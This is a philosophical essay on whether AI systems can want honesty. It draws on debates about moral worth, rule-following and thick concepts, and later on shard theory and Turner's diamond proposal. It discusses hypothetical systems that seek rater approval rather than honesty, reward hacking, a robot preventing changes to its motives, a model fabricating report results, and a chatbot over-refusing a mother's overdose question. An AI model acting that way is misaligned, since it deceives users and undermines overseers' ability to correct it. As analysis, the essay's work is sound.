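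Arpaly argues that even if some invisible hand made the profit motive reliably lead to right action, it would still seem an accident that the shopkeeper acted well. On her view, then, the problem isn't that profit and honesty sometimes conflict. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* because he likes scandal. What attracts that reader to the novel has nothing to do with what makes it great.

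Arpaly's best-known example is the opposite of the shopkeeper. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, though he has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. Huck looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, can't find one, and decides to turn him in because he thinks it is right. But when he gets the chance, he can't do it, and he concludes that he is a bad boy.

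Jonathan Bennett thought Huck was simply soft-hearted. Arpaly thinks Huck can't betray Jim because he has come, during their time together on the raft, to see Jim as a person much like himself. If so, Huck is moved by what makes it right to help Jim, although he doesn't believe, even unconsciously, that he is doing right. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, asks whether philosophers have found the right motives in the episode. But Arpaly's argument requires only that someone could have these motives, and less dramatic examples would do. In a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, she describes Ted, who thinks drinking is immoral but buys his friend Clarissa a drink during a crisis because he can see it will do her good.

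We can construct a similar case for honesty. A clerk has learned from his employer that honesty means loyalty to the firm. A customer asks about a heater, and the sales script leaves out a fault he knows about. He tells her about it because he can't stand to let her believe something false, then goes home ashamed because he thinks he was dishonest. He seems to want what is honest, even though his concept of honesty, or at least his understanding of it, gave him a reason to keep quiet.

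How Huck thinks about his action still matters. According to a review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that a person of good will wants the right things and conceives of them in the right way. Huck deserves praise if he wants everyone to be treated with respect, but not if he only wants never to turn in a friend, because a friend might be about to do something dreadful that the authorities could prevent. They don't require Huck to think of what he does as right, but they do require him to have a concept that fits what actually matters. This is a weaker demand than Kant's, but B might still fail to meet it.

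### The charge that Huck is right only by accident

Other philosophers are less impressed by Huck's case. In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, Paulina Sliwa argues that an action has moral worth only if the agent cares about doing what is right and knows that the action is right. Johnson King likewise thinks people deserve praise for acting rightly only if they were trying to act rightly.

Their objection starts from the fact that the features that usually make an act right don't always do so. For example, dividing disputed land fairly is usually right, but not if it would have catastrophic effects. Someone who cares about fairness and not about rightness would divide the land fairly in both cases. Sliwa argues that when such a person does the right thing, she does it by accident. A person who wanted to do the right thing, and knew what it was, would distinguish between the two cases.

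Julia Markovits replies that an action has moral worth when the agent's reasons for doing it match the reasons that make it right, provided that she isn't acting on them for the sake of something else. This excludes the shopkeeper, whose reason is profit. It seems to cover the woman who divides the land fairly when fairness is what makes the division right. She might have made a mistake in another case, but she did the right thing here for the reason that made it right. Coates (2021) defends a similar view in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions* by appealing to conditional reasons. One way to develop the idea is to say that fairness is a reason to divide the land only if nothing terrible would follow, and that a good person responds to this condition as well as to the fairness. Howard argues in *One Desire Too Many* that the objection misunderstands how luck bears on moral worth.

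Howard's third reading suggests another reply. An act is right when the features in its favour outweigh those against it, so on this reading Jules wants what is right only if he wants acts because their good features are strong enough. He wouldn't divide the land fairly if doing so led to a catastrophe. He can be as careful as Sliwa wants without using the concept of rightness, although he now has to respond to something much more complicated than fairness.

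Having the concept of rightness doesn't by itself prevent someone from doing the right thing by accident either. Arpaly imagines an extremist, Ron, who thinks that there is generally nothing wrong with killing people but that it is wrong for him to kill a fellow Jew. He would like to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He succeeds, but only by luck. Sliwa could answer that Ron doesn't know that killing Tamara would be wrong. But then whether he does right by accident depends in large part on his knowledge, and not just on his desire to do right.

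Arpaly argues in her later paper that we can't give credit both for wanting rightness as such and for acting as Huck does. If wanting to do right earns credit, it should also excuse people who mistakenly think they are doing right. But the kind of ignorance that removes blame can also remove credit. If Eve gives Sasha poison that she believes is vitamins, we don't blame her, and if she gives him vitamins that she believes are poison, we don't admire her. If moral ignorance works the same way, Huck earns no credit for helping Jim, since he thinks it is wrong.

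This debate is about who deserves credit, so Sliwa can deny that Huck's action has moral worth and still accept that he wants to protect Jim. Even if her objection succeeds, it doesn't follow that a system without the concept of honesty can't want what is honest. The objection is more useful as a warning that such a system may go wrong when circumstances change. In *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, Isserow (2019) observes that we don't usually think the worth of an action depends on what the person would have done in other circumstances, but that acting well non-accidentally does seem to depend on this. She thinks neither side can accommodate both ideas. The conflict matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system, because they mostly need to know what the system would do in other circumstances.

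### Testing B with a misleading truth

To apply Howard's condition to honesty, we need to know which features make a statement honest. On the usual definition, there are two.

1. The speaker believes what she asserts.
2. She doesn't choose her words to give the hearer a belief that she holds false.

Truth isn't on the list because an assertion can be honest without being true (Dougherty 2024, *Honesty and the Truth*). The first feature concerns the speaker's beliefs, and the second also concerns what the hearer will come to believe.

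Suppose a car dealer uses B as a chatbot. B believes that a certain car was in a crash in March and passed an inspection in June. A customer asks whether the car has ever been in an accident.

B discards the first candidate answer, "No", as a mismatch. This is what Howard's condition requires for the first feature, since B discards false answers generally, whoever is asking, because of the mismatch. Raters' approval of matching answers during training explains how B came to have this check, but not what B is after when it uses it. Similarly, evolution may have made parents love their children because this helped to pass on their genes, but it doesn't follow that parents love them for the sake of their genes.

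The second candidate is "It passed a full inspection in June". B believes this, so it gives the answer, and the customer concludes that the car has never been in a crash. B hasn't tried to deceive him, because nothing in B represents what he will believe. But for the same reason, B has no reason to reject the answer. If further training on sales figures made answers like this more common, B's check wouldn't reject any of them.

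A more accurate check or more knowledge about cars wouldn't help B do better, because the answer already matches what B holds true. B resembles the Huck who only wants never to turn in a friend. That desire happens to lead him to the right action in Jim's case, just as B's desire happens to lead to honest answers when the only alternative is an outright falsehood.

Suppose engineers add a second check. The extended B predicts what the reader will believe after reading each candidate answer, and discards the answer if it would give the reader a new belief that B considers false. It would discard the answer about the inspection and tell the customer about the crash. It still couldn't think that the car's previous owner was honest, or wonder whether honesty matters more than tact, because both checks apply only to its own answers. But if it wants anything, it wants answers with roughly the features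 that make statements honest, and it wants them for those features.

On this view, a system that wants what is honest must represent the features that make a statement honest, but it needn't represent honesty itself. This position falls between two discussed earlier. It requires more than the right dispositions, because those features have to explain what the system does. But it doesn't require the concept of honesty, provided that a system can pick out honest statements by such features without already understanding what they have in common.

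The features are more demanding than they look. If the customer believes that all car dealers are liars, telling him about the crash may leave him with a new false belief, such as that the damage was far worse than the dealer admits. The extended B would discard this answer, though it is honest. An honest speaker can also decline to name the previous owner, even if the customer draws the wrong conclusion from her silence. To handle such cases, the system would have to distinguish misleading someone from failing to prevent a mistake, which probably requires representing what its own answers are meant to achieve. It would then have most of the components of the concept of a lie, though it could still apply them only to its own answers.

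We might also have the wrong list. The philosopher Christian Miller, interviewed in Miller's Book Review's *Can We Be Honest?*, counts bullshitting, cheating and even stealing as dishonest, and he mentions the sources and citations that AI systems make up. Suppose a candidate answer cites a report that B knows nothing about. The citation doesn't conflict with anything B holds true, so if only a conflict counts as a mismatch, B will give it. To avoid this, B would have to discard every claim it doesn't hold true, not just those it holds false.

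Nathan Howard and Nick Laskowski depart further from the usual definition. According to University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026), they argue that bullshit and brazen dishonesty are cases of dishonesty without lying, and that acting honestly means following the rules that others trust you to follow. Laskowski applies a related idea to AI in a book chapter summarised in MINT's *Honest AI*. He argues that conversational systems should be honest and not merely truthful, and he bases his theory of AI honesty on vindicating people's expectations. If he and Howard are right, even the extended B doesn't represent what honesty consists in, because it doesn't represent what its users trust it to do. Philosophers disagree about what honesty is, and until we know, we can't say which representations a system needs in order to want what is honest.

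### How A, C and D fare

A's answers happen to be honest, so at most it wants particular acts that are honest. Howard's condition requires the agent to want anything that has the feature, and A doesn't favour answers that match what it holds true over the false sentences that a fault can add. This answers the objection that A meets the first part of the definition of honesty for the right reason, since its stored answer is what it holds true and so it gives that answer because it holds it true.

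C is the AI version of Kant's shopkeeper, with raters in place of customers. It may know which answers are honest and, if it expects raters to approve of honesty, choose them because they are honest. It would then think of the answers it wants as honest, but want them only as a means to approval. Howard sets aside desires like this, such as wanting to do what is right in order to be praised.

Arpaly's point about the invisible hand makes C's position worse than it seemed on the dispositional view. Suppose the raters were right about honesty in every possible situation. C would then always answer honestly, and wanting approval would be the same as wanting honesty on Stalnaker's definition. The two would still differ on Howard's condition, because approval isn't what makes an answer honest. C would be like the collector who wants triangles with equal angles.

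D wants to avoid lies and thinks of them as lies. But if it has the traditional concept of a lie, it may give the customer the same misleading answer as B, just as it would allow Mary's answer about Valentino. The extended B, which has no concept of a lie, would be more honest than D.

A better comparison is with a version of D that has the concept of honesty and rejects whatever it classes as dishonest. If this system learned that true statements can be dishonest, it would stop giving answers like the one about the inspection, without anyone having to build it a second check. Johnson King values this in people who are trying to act rightly, because part of trying is finding out what is right. B can't improve in this way, since no discovery about honesty would affect what it discards.

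But a system that can learn more about honesty can also be misled about it. Arpaly distinguishes the two kinds of motive with an example. Diana de Dicto wants to do what is right as such, while Deirdre de Rey cares about the things that make acts right. A clever book convinces them both that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, and Deirdre still refuses. Similarly, the version of D that wants honesty as such would start telling a customer comforting falsehoods about a car he has already bought if someone persuaded it that this wasn't dishonest. The extended B would still discard those falsehoods, because they would conflict with what it holds true.

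## Whether an agent can follow a norm it does not grasp

Much of what developers want from an honest system is that it not lie or mislead. Prohibitions like these are easy to obey by accident. A stone has never lied to anyone, but it doesn't want to avoid lying. A has never lied either, and it can't. If a fault makes it print that the capital of France is Lyon, that is a misprint, like one in an encyclopedia, because A isn't trying to tell anyone anything. So we need a way to distinguish a desire not to lie from an inability to lie, or from a mere absence of lies, before we ask whether that desire requires the concept of a lie.

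### Tests for a desire behind a prohibition

Four questions help.

1. Could the agent lie if it had a reason to?
2. Will it give up something else it wants in order to stay truthful?
3. Does it find new ways to stay truthful when its usual way fails?
4. Does it correct itself after a slip?

The question about ability needs some care, because honest people sometimes say that they couldn't lie. Suppose Grete can't bring herself to lie to her sister on the phone, and Otto can't lie to his because he has lost his voice. If they both stopped caring about honesty, Grete could lie but Otto still couldn't speak. Her inability comes from what she wants, so it is evidence of a desire. B is a little like Grete, because it produces false candidate answers and would give them if engineers removed its check. But a spam filter works in the same way, so this is weak evidence that B wants anything.

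Sacrifice is better evidence of wanting to be honest. An estate agent who loses a sale because she won't say that a bad roof is sound must care more about not lying than about the sale. But if a dealer loses a sale because B refuses to say that a car has never been in an accident, B has sacrificed nothing unless it also wants sales. A system that wanted only to be truthful would fail this test because it would have nothing to sacrifice, so passing is stronger evidence than failing.

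People who care about honesty often take steps to avoid lying before anyone asks them a question. Suppose a doctor has promised a patient not to reveal his diagnosis, and she expects his son to ask about it. She decides beforehand to say that she can't discuss it, so that she won't have to invent something on the spot. B takes no such precautions, because its check runs only when there is a candidate answer. The check ends when the answer goes out, so B also never corrects a slip, whereas D can recognise that something it said yesterday was a lie and take it back.

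C would pass all four tests for a desire for approval. It could displease its raters, it gives up other things to please them, it finds new ways to please them, and it apologises when it fails. So the tests can show that a system wants something, but not that it wants honesty.

None of the questions mentions concepts. An agent could pass the tests for something narrower than avoiding lies, such as keeping its answers consistent with its beliefs. But the doctor had to recognise that a reply would be a lie before the conversation happened. The more varied an agent's precautions and corrections are, the harder it is to see how it could manage them without something like the concept of honesty.

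### Conforming to a rule and grasping it

A rule can explain what an agent does even if the agent has never thought of the rule. Wilfrid Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, called such conduct pattern-governed behaviour. It fits a pattern because something has reinforced the tendency to fit it and extinguished the tendency to depart from it, not because the agent intends to fit it. Natural selection did this for the signals bees give one another, and parents do it on purpose when they teach a child to talk.

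A stone merely conforms to the rule against lying. Its silence isn't pattern-governed, because no rule about lying helped produce it. A speaker who withdraws a remark because she realises it was a lie is acting on her grasp of the rule. A child learning to talk is somewhere in between. The rules of the language help explain what he says, but only because his parents know them.

O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, explains Sellars's distinction between two types of rule. A rule of criticism says how things ought to be, while a rule of action says what someone ought to do. For example, a clock ought to strike on the hour, but the clockmaker, not the clock, has to act on that rule. Similarly, English speakers ought to respond to red apples by thinking that the apples are red, so parents ought to correct children who call them green.

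Reward training fits this description closely. The developers think that a model's answers ought to match what it holds true, so they have raters reward the answers that do. The model comes to conform to the rule because people were trying to apply it, though training may reinforce a pattern the trainers didn't intend, as C illustrates. Sellars also thought that the most important patterns in language are negative, such as never saying both that it is raining and that it isn't. He thought the rules behind these patterns work as constraints rather than incentives. B's check is a constraint of this kind because all it does is reject.

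Sellars's account of candour makes it less surprising that a system could be truthful without wanting to be. He suggested, as a deliberate oversimplification, that we model thinking on saying things out loud. A young child simply says what he thinks. Later he learns to keep his thoughts to himself, which Sellars compared to adding an on-off switch. Using words to get someone else to believe something is a further skill. If this is roughly right, candour comes first and needs no motive, because a young child who reports what happened is just thinking out loud.

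Even adults don't consult rules for most of what they think. Sellars imagined two people, Jones and Smith. Jones thinks that all men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men. Smith thinks that he is entitled to say that all men are mortal, so he is entitled to say that no non-mortals are men. Only Jones is drawing the inference. Smith is reasoning about what he may say, and to do that he has to draw other inferences as Jones does, without thinking about whether he is entitled to them. D is in Smith's position. It rejects an answer because it classes the answer as a lie, but it doesn't need to consult a further rule about how to class things. So it can't be an objection to B that its check runs without any thought of a rule.

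B lacks the later stage that Sellars described, in which a speaker can criticise what people say, including what he says himself, and "become one who trains himself". *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on Sellars and John Haugeland, argues that genuine rule-following also requires resilience. An agent that keeps to its rule only while nothing goes wrong seems to have only a habit, and correcting slips is one way to have more than a habit.

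Philosophers disagree about whether reward training can bring a model into a rule-governed practice. Reto Gubelmann (2024) thinks it can, at least for some uses of language. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that a model doesn't understand a reward as a reason, can't decide whether to accept it, and bears no responsibility for what it says. On this view, people use the model within their practices, but it doesn't take part in them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly holds that the reader, not the model, applies the rules. The model supplies plausible text, which a person interprets as a move in a conversation.

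These are good reasons to doubt that a model obeys rules as an adult does. They are weaker reasons to deny that rules shape its conduct. A toddler doesn't understand praise as a reason he could reject either, yet praise still shapes what he does. Some models also do part of a trainer's job by scoring other models' answers against written principles. We can't tell from the scores alone whether such a model grasps the principles or has only learned another pattern.

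### McDowell's argument for needing the concept

John McDowell's work suggests that an agent without the right concept would go wrong once it had to continue without its trainers. His argument concerns thick concepts, such as cruelty, courage and honesty, which both describe and evaluate. According to Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, McDowell's opponents thought that we could separate the description from the evaluation. On their view, "cruel" picks out a certain kind of act and adds disapproval, so someone with no idea what was wrong with cruelty could still learn which acts were cruel, much as he might learn which birds were finches.

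McDowell replied with an idea from Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add two and writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1,000. Then he writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit both his rule and ours, because any finite list of examples fits many rules. People usually continue a series in the same way because the same continuation seems natural to them.

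1. We learn what cruelty is from a limited number of examples, and then apply the concept to new ones.
2. Cruel acts may have nothing in common that we could pick out without some sense of what is bad about them. Kicking a dog is cruel, and so is reading a classmate's diary aloud or praising a nervous singer with a smirk.
3. A learner without that sense would see no pattern to continue.
4. He would therefore go wrong with new cases, except by luck.

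The second step is the claim that the acts share no such pattern at all, so a larger vocabulary or a longer description wouldn't help.

If the argument holds for honesty, a system that lacks the concept but is trained on examples of honest conduct will learn some superficial pattern and keep following it when it no longer leads to honest conduct. B does this when it discards an actor's line. But the argument doesn't imply that the system must care about honesty. McDowell required an outsider to make sense of an evaluation, but not to share it. A bully, for example, may know better than anyone which remark will be cruel. C could therefore meet McDowell's requirement without being moved by honesty.

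The argument is also weaker for lying than for cruelty. We can describe lying as asserting what one believes is false in order to deceive, without implying that it is bad. This description gives an outsider a pattern to follow. Such a pattern is harder to find for honesty in the broader sense, which depends on when silence misleads and what people are entitled to expect.

### Whether learners must find a pattern

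Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith answered this kind of argument in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Suppose we learn that someone broke a promise, and we think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we decide she acted rightly. Finally, we learn that many more people died as a result, and we again think she acted wrongly. Each time, a plain description of what happened changed our judgement.

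Jackson and his colleagues reply that if right acts had no pattern at the level of plain description, a few examples would not help us judge the next case. But we do learn moral words from examples and apply them to acts we have never met before, so there must be a pattern to learn, though it may be complicated. They could accept that the same feature counts in favour of one act and against another. In the promise example, all three judgements fit the simple rule that we should keep a promise unless breaking it would save lives on balance.

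McDowell's defenders can say that only an insider can see the pattern. A child who winces when someone else cries learns from more than a list of examples, because she already responds to some of the things that make acts cruel. This is a plausible account of how people learn. But if cruel acts are the ones that provoke certain responses in people like us, an outsider could learn to predict those responses. C learns to predict its raters' responses this way, so it can apply "cruel" as they do even if no cruel act ever troubles it.

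Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that there is always a pattern to learn, this may not help B much. The pattern may be far too complicated for a simple check, and a system that learned it by modelling people who have the concept of honesty would itself have acquired much of that concept.

Trained networks seem relevant because they learn from examples rather than from a stated rule. Weinberger (2024), in *The Rise of Particulars*, points out that machine learning generalises from correlations instead of deriving judgements from universal principles. Tsu defends the related view that people can perceive moral properties without relying on rules, and some philosophers who share this view cite neural networks in support. But a network can still follow a pattern when we can't write down a rule for it, because its weights turn each description into a verdict in a definite way. If a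 network classified new acts correctly, Jackson, Pettit and Smith could treat it as an example of what they had in mind.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes one promising result. Language models represent phrases as points in a space with many dimensions, and Patrick Schramowski and colleagues found a direction in this space that agreed well with people's ratings of what is socially acceptable. This doesn't refute McDowell, because the models had learned from text by people who already used words like "cruel", so they could copy these insiders' judgements as well as the descriptions.

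A fairer test would remove the insiders' hints. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) did roughly this, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*. On standard ethical stories, language models generally did better than people without expert training. On new stories that buried the important facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words, several models did worse than people. This suggests that those models, now old, relied partly on writers having already marked what mattered. But *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that the open-ended format understated what the models could do, and reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. Even the worse result wouldn't prove there was no pattern to find, since people found it in the same stories.

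### Why harm is harder than lying

To tell whether an act harms someone, we usually have to compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. A patient is in more pain the day after an appendix operation than the day before, but the surgeon hasn't harmed her, because without the operation she would have died. On a common account, an act harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it.

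B's check compares two things inside B, but a check for harm would have to compare a future that will happen with one that won't and judge which is better for the person. That would require a good model of the world and some idea of what makes a life go well.

It isn't always clear which comparison to make. Suppose a mother tells a chatbot that her son has swallowed some of her iron tablets and asks what to do, and the chatbot refuses to discuss overdoses. The boy is worse off than if it had given a helpful answer, but little worse off than if she'd had no chatbot to ask, apart from the time she lost. Whether the chatbot harmed him or merely failed to help depends on which comparison we should make. The account also has trouble with cases where something else would have caused the same harm. If a chatbot helps a man empty his aunt's bank account, and another program would otherwise have helped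 him, the chatbot hasn't made his aunt worse off, yet it still seems to have helped harm her.

A developer might avoid these difficulties by giving the chatbot a list of forbidden topics, such as overdoses, weapons and fraud, which it could recognise by their typical words and refuse to discuss. This wouldn't require any representation of harm, and it might work well on the requests the developer had in mind. But it would fail the mother. It would also fail a man who asked for a recipe for white mushrooms he had just picked in the woods, because cooking isn't on the list.

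Adding more topics to the list would make the agent refuse more people who need help, and the list still wouldn't be complete. A broken arm, a leaked diagnosis, a bad investment and a rumour can all harm someone, and new technology keeps creating more ways to be harmed. All of these leave someone worse off, which is already an evaluation. McDowell's argument is therefore more convincing for harm than for lying. An agent that reliably avoided harm in unfamiliar situations would have to represent how people's lives would go and which outcomes were worse for them. It is hard to say what else it would need in order to have the concept of harm, except perhaps the ability to apply it to what other agents do.

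Refusing is also a safer way to avoid lying than to avoid harm, as the mother's case shows. A system that says nothing does not lie, although its silence may sometimes mislead.

Older language models show evidence of both kinds of processing. In research that MINT Lab summarises, GPT-4 and Claude 2 distinguished avoidable harms from unavoidable ones roughly as people do, which suggests some sensitivity to what would have happened otherwise. In a 2022 study of when it is acceptable to break a rule, models relied heavily on particular keywords and the literal rule, and less on the rule's purpose. A model that works this way may have learned something more like a list.

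### Moral performance and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) draws a distinction that resembles Sellars's, between moral performance and moral competence. As co-author Joshua May explained to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May doesn't think current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

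The terms "competence" and "performance" go back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. For Chomsky, competence is a speaker's knowledge of her language, and performance is her use of it. A tired speaker makes mistakes, so her performance can fall short of her competence. The worry about language models is the reverse, that they perform better than their competence justifies. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

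Haas and colleagues propose testing for competence by changing the details of a case, some of which matter morally and some of which don't. For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong, but it usually isn't when you are planning her surprise party. A competent model's judgement should change when the party is added, but not when the lie is moved from Monday to Tuesday. It also shouldn't change with the format of the question, although researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question in open-ended and multiple-choice form.

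B would fail the party test because, when asked to write "We're just having a quiet dinner", it would discard the sentence as a mismatch whatever the occasion. C would pass, because its raters also think that the party matters and the day doesn't. UAB Reporter says that the tests therefore need unfamiliar questions designed to defeat a model's ability to guess what we want to hear. Such questions would help with C only if they made it guess wrong.

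The definition of competence is also ambiguous, because C may competently judge that a lie would be wrong and still tell it to please its raters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* mentions a stronger sense of moral competence that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. The paper says that current models lack this competence, and C would lack it too.

*Limitations of Computational Morality* criticises attempts to build moral machines before anyone has properly analysed what moral competence is. The criticism seems fair, because researchers use the term to mean different things. Kilov and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Taken literally, this might include an agent that merely conforms to those principles, which Haas and colleagues wanted to exclude. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*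 proposes testing for structural conditions instead of comparing models with people. This avoids assuming that a competent model must reason as we do, but a model with terrible values might meet purely structural conditions.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, distinguish the ability to understand moral concepts from the ability to act on that understanding. They surveyed 69 papers that tested language models' ethics and found that almost all presented cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. By their count, only one gave models a raw stream of information. Even so, they think models understand morality much better than they behave, and that developers could use this understanding to improve the models' behaviour.

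The one exception in their survey illustrates how this might work. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used a language model's knowledge of ordinary morality to steer agents learning to play text-based games. According to MINT Lab, the agents' immoral behaviour fell by 39%, and they did no worse at the games. The agents conformed to moral norms more often, but any grasp of those norms belonged to the language model that steered them.

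## Whether training ties motives to concepts the system already has

Language models seem to learn much of the concept of a lie from text before anyone rewards them for an answer. If reward training tends to build motives out of concepts a model already has, it may produce systems more like D than like A or B. But a model also learns many other concepts from the same text, such as what people like to hear, and training could build a motive out of one of those instead.

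### The argument from order

Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, but hardly anyone wants to maximise their genetic fitness. People use contraception and love adopted children. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat evolution as a warning about AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect training to produce a messy mix of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards at the time but lead to disaster later.

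Shortly before joining Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote an essay about the book and pointed out a difference between evolution and AI training.

1. Humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so natural selection couldn't have made them want it as such.
2. Pretraining on human text requires language models to understand what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean at an early stage.
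3. When reward training starts, these concepts are already available for it to build motives from.
4. This makes it more likely that the system's motives will involve them.

Carlsmith adds that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it, as C does, so his conclusion is only about what is likely.

The comparison with evolution also has a weakness. Our ancestors presumably understood what a child was long before anyone knew about genes, and a desire to have as many children as possible would have spread their genes fairly well. Most people don't have that desire, so having the concept was not enough to produce it. One explanation is that genes can't easily act on concepts that each brain has to learn for itself. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, which assesses a set of ideas about how reward forms motives, tentatively accepts that people acquire most of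 their complex values during their lives, with help from simpler, inborn reward circuits. For example, people value photographs of their past, although there were no photographs when humans evolved.

If this is right, a child's upbringing is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is. A child who already knows what a lie is can learn from a scolding that she shouldn't lie. But she also knows what getting caught is, so she might learn only that she shouldn't get caught.

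Carlsmith thinks experience with AI systems so far supports his side. Fairly basic training methods have produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations, which would be surprising if the systems' motives were entirely alien. Researchers also keep finding internal states that correspond to human concepts, though he warns that they are more likely to notice the states they can recognise. The behaviour is weaker evidence for honesty than it looks, because C would also behave well in new situations wherever it expected raters to approve.

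He still thinks it quite plausible that the motives of AI systems are strange and will remain so. In his view, this may not matter much if developers mainly want systems to refuse certain things. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it classifies some pictures differently than people do. Similarly, a system might have an odd notion of lying and still refuse to lie in every situation it actually meets. But B's answer about the car's inspection shows that an odd notion of lying can go wrong even on ordinary questions.

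### Turner's diamond proposal

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Alex Turner (2022) described in detail how reward might attach a motive to an existing concept, using the example of a robot that comes to want diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the question of what people value, so for his purposes it doesn't matter if the robot kills everyone, as long as it goes on to make lots of diamonds.

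1. The robot's network learns from a large body of general data, with more than the usual amount about diamonds. It also learns to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. It now has a concept of a diamond.
2. Developers reward the robot for approaching diamonds. Because the network already represents diamonds, a small change to it is enough to produce the tendency "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it".
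3. The developers put a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object where the diamond was, and penalise the robot for approaching. A tendency to approach anything shiny now does badly.
4. The tasks become harder and include mazes and games of chess, but each one ends near a diamond. The robot also acquires other motives, such as wanting to win games. The desire for diamonds grows most because diamonds are present at every reward.
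5. The robot learns to plan. The developers reward it for choosing an even chance of five diamonds over a guaranteed two, so that it tries to get more of them.
6. The robot comes to understand its own training. It predicts that some changes to its motives would lead to fewer diamonds, so it prevents those changes.

Turner calls the tendencies that reward builds in this way "shards". *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* defines a shard as a set of computations that arise in certain contexts and helped the system get reward in the past. It points out that reward can also strengthen a useless action that came just before a useful one. If the robot scratched the floor before reaching a diamond, it might do so more often afterwards.

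We can adapt the proposal to honesty by replacing the diamond with a lie and the reward with a penalty. The second step would then produce the tendency "if a candidate answer is a lie, discard it". In the third step, developers would reward the system for giving answers that resemble lies, such as jokes, honest mistakes and lines for a play, when appropriate. A system like B would do badly on the play, so this training would favour D over B.

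The first step is less straightforward for honesty. In the comments on Turner's proposal, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth pointed out that having the concept of a diamond isn't the same as having the concept of approaching or producing one. Training has to build these out of simpler concepts. Likewise, a language model may recognise that a character in a novel is lying without already being able to recognise that its own next answer would be a lie.

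### Which concept the reward strengthens

Wentworth's main objection, which he thought was fatal to the plan, was that people make mistakes when they give rewards. If the developers sometimes reward the robot for approaching a convincing fake diamond, a tendency to approach whatever people take for a diamond will earn more reward than a tendency to approach diamonds, so training will strengthen the first tendency more.

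Turner replied that at this early stage the robot has a concept of a diamond but has never encountered the process by which people decide what to reward, so training will use the diamond concept, and a few mistaken rewards will only weakly strengthen other tendencies. Quintin Pope, who also works on shard theory, added that people don't usually aim to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains. Most people never learn that the circuits exist, and even neuroscientists don't usually aim to stimulate them. He thought it was hard for a network to infer a hidden process behind its rewards, and easier for it to memorise a few exceptions to a simple rule.

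Wentworth answered that the robot doesn't need to understand the whole process if people's mistakes follow a simple pattern. He mentioned that a robot trained to grasp a ball had learned to hold its gripper in front of the ball so that it looked as if it had grasped it.

Pope expected the robot to end up with many overlapping tendencies. It might prefer polished diamonds to rough ones, but it would still want diamonds. Wentworth doubted that a mixture would be much safer, because he expected the tendencies that exploited people's mistakes to gain strength quickly and take over. Another commenter questioned whether the order of training matters so much in very large networks, since each training step changes them less. Nobody settled these questions, although Turner said he had become a little more worried about mistaken rewards.

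His reply to Wentworth is less convincing for a language model than for a robot. The robot hasn't yet met the people who judge it, but a language model has read about flattery, exam technique, popular misconceptions and salesmen who tell customers what they want to hear. It probably has the concept of an answer people will approve of before its reward training begins. The argument from order therefore supports C as well as D. It is a reason to expect a model's motives to involve concepts that are common in human text, and honesty and approval are both common there.

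### Soares's replies

Soares doubts that the diamond proposal would produce a capable robot that wants diamonds. A robot that only practised approaching diamonds would never learn to think well. But if developers gave it tasks that required thought, the rewards would also strengthen motives that have little to do with diamonds, such as a drive to understand the world or to use its memory efficiently. The motives that did concern diamonds might be desires for glittering things, for stones cut in a particular style, or for being near a diamond. A robot that only wanted to be near diamonds would have no reason to make new ones elsewhere.

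Soares also worries about what will happen when the system starts to resolve conflicts among its motives. He compares this to how most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about people they can't see, or might decide that they have been caring too much about the ones they can. Soares thinks the outcome depends on small details of how the person thinks, and that the motive that is strongest beforehand won't necessarily win.

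A model's honesty could be inconsistent in a similar way. Suppose it never lies to people in conversation but invents results in automated reports that it thinks nobody reads. If it notices the inconsistency, it might start writing honest reports, or it might conclude that honesty only mattered for getting along with people. A system that can think about its own honesty may therefore abandon it, like the version of D that someone could persuade to tell comforting falsehoods.

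Turner's sixth step partly answers this, since a robot that wants diamonds has a reason to avoid changes that would make it want them less. Soares replies that this explains how the robot could discover it has several motives, but not why the desire for diamonds should prevail over the others.

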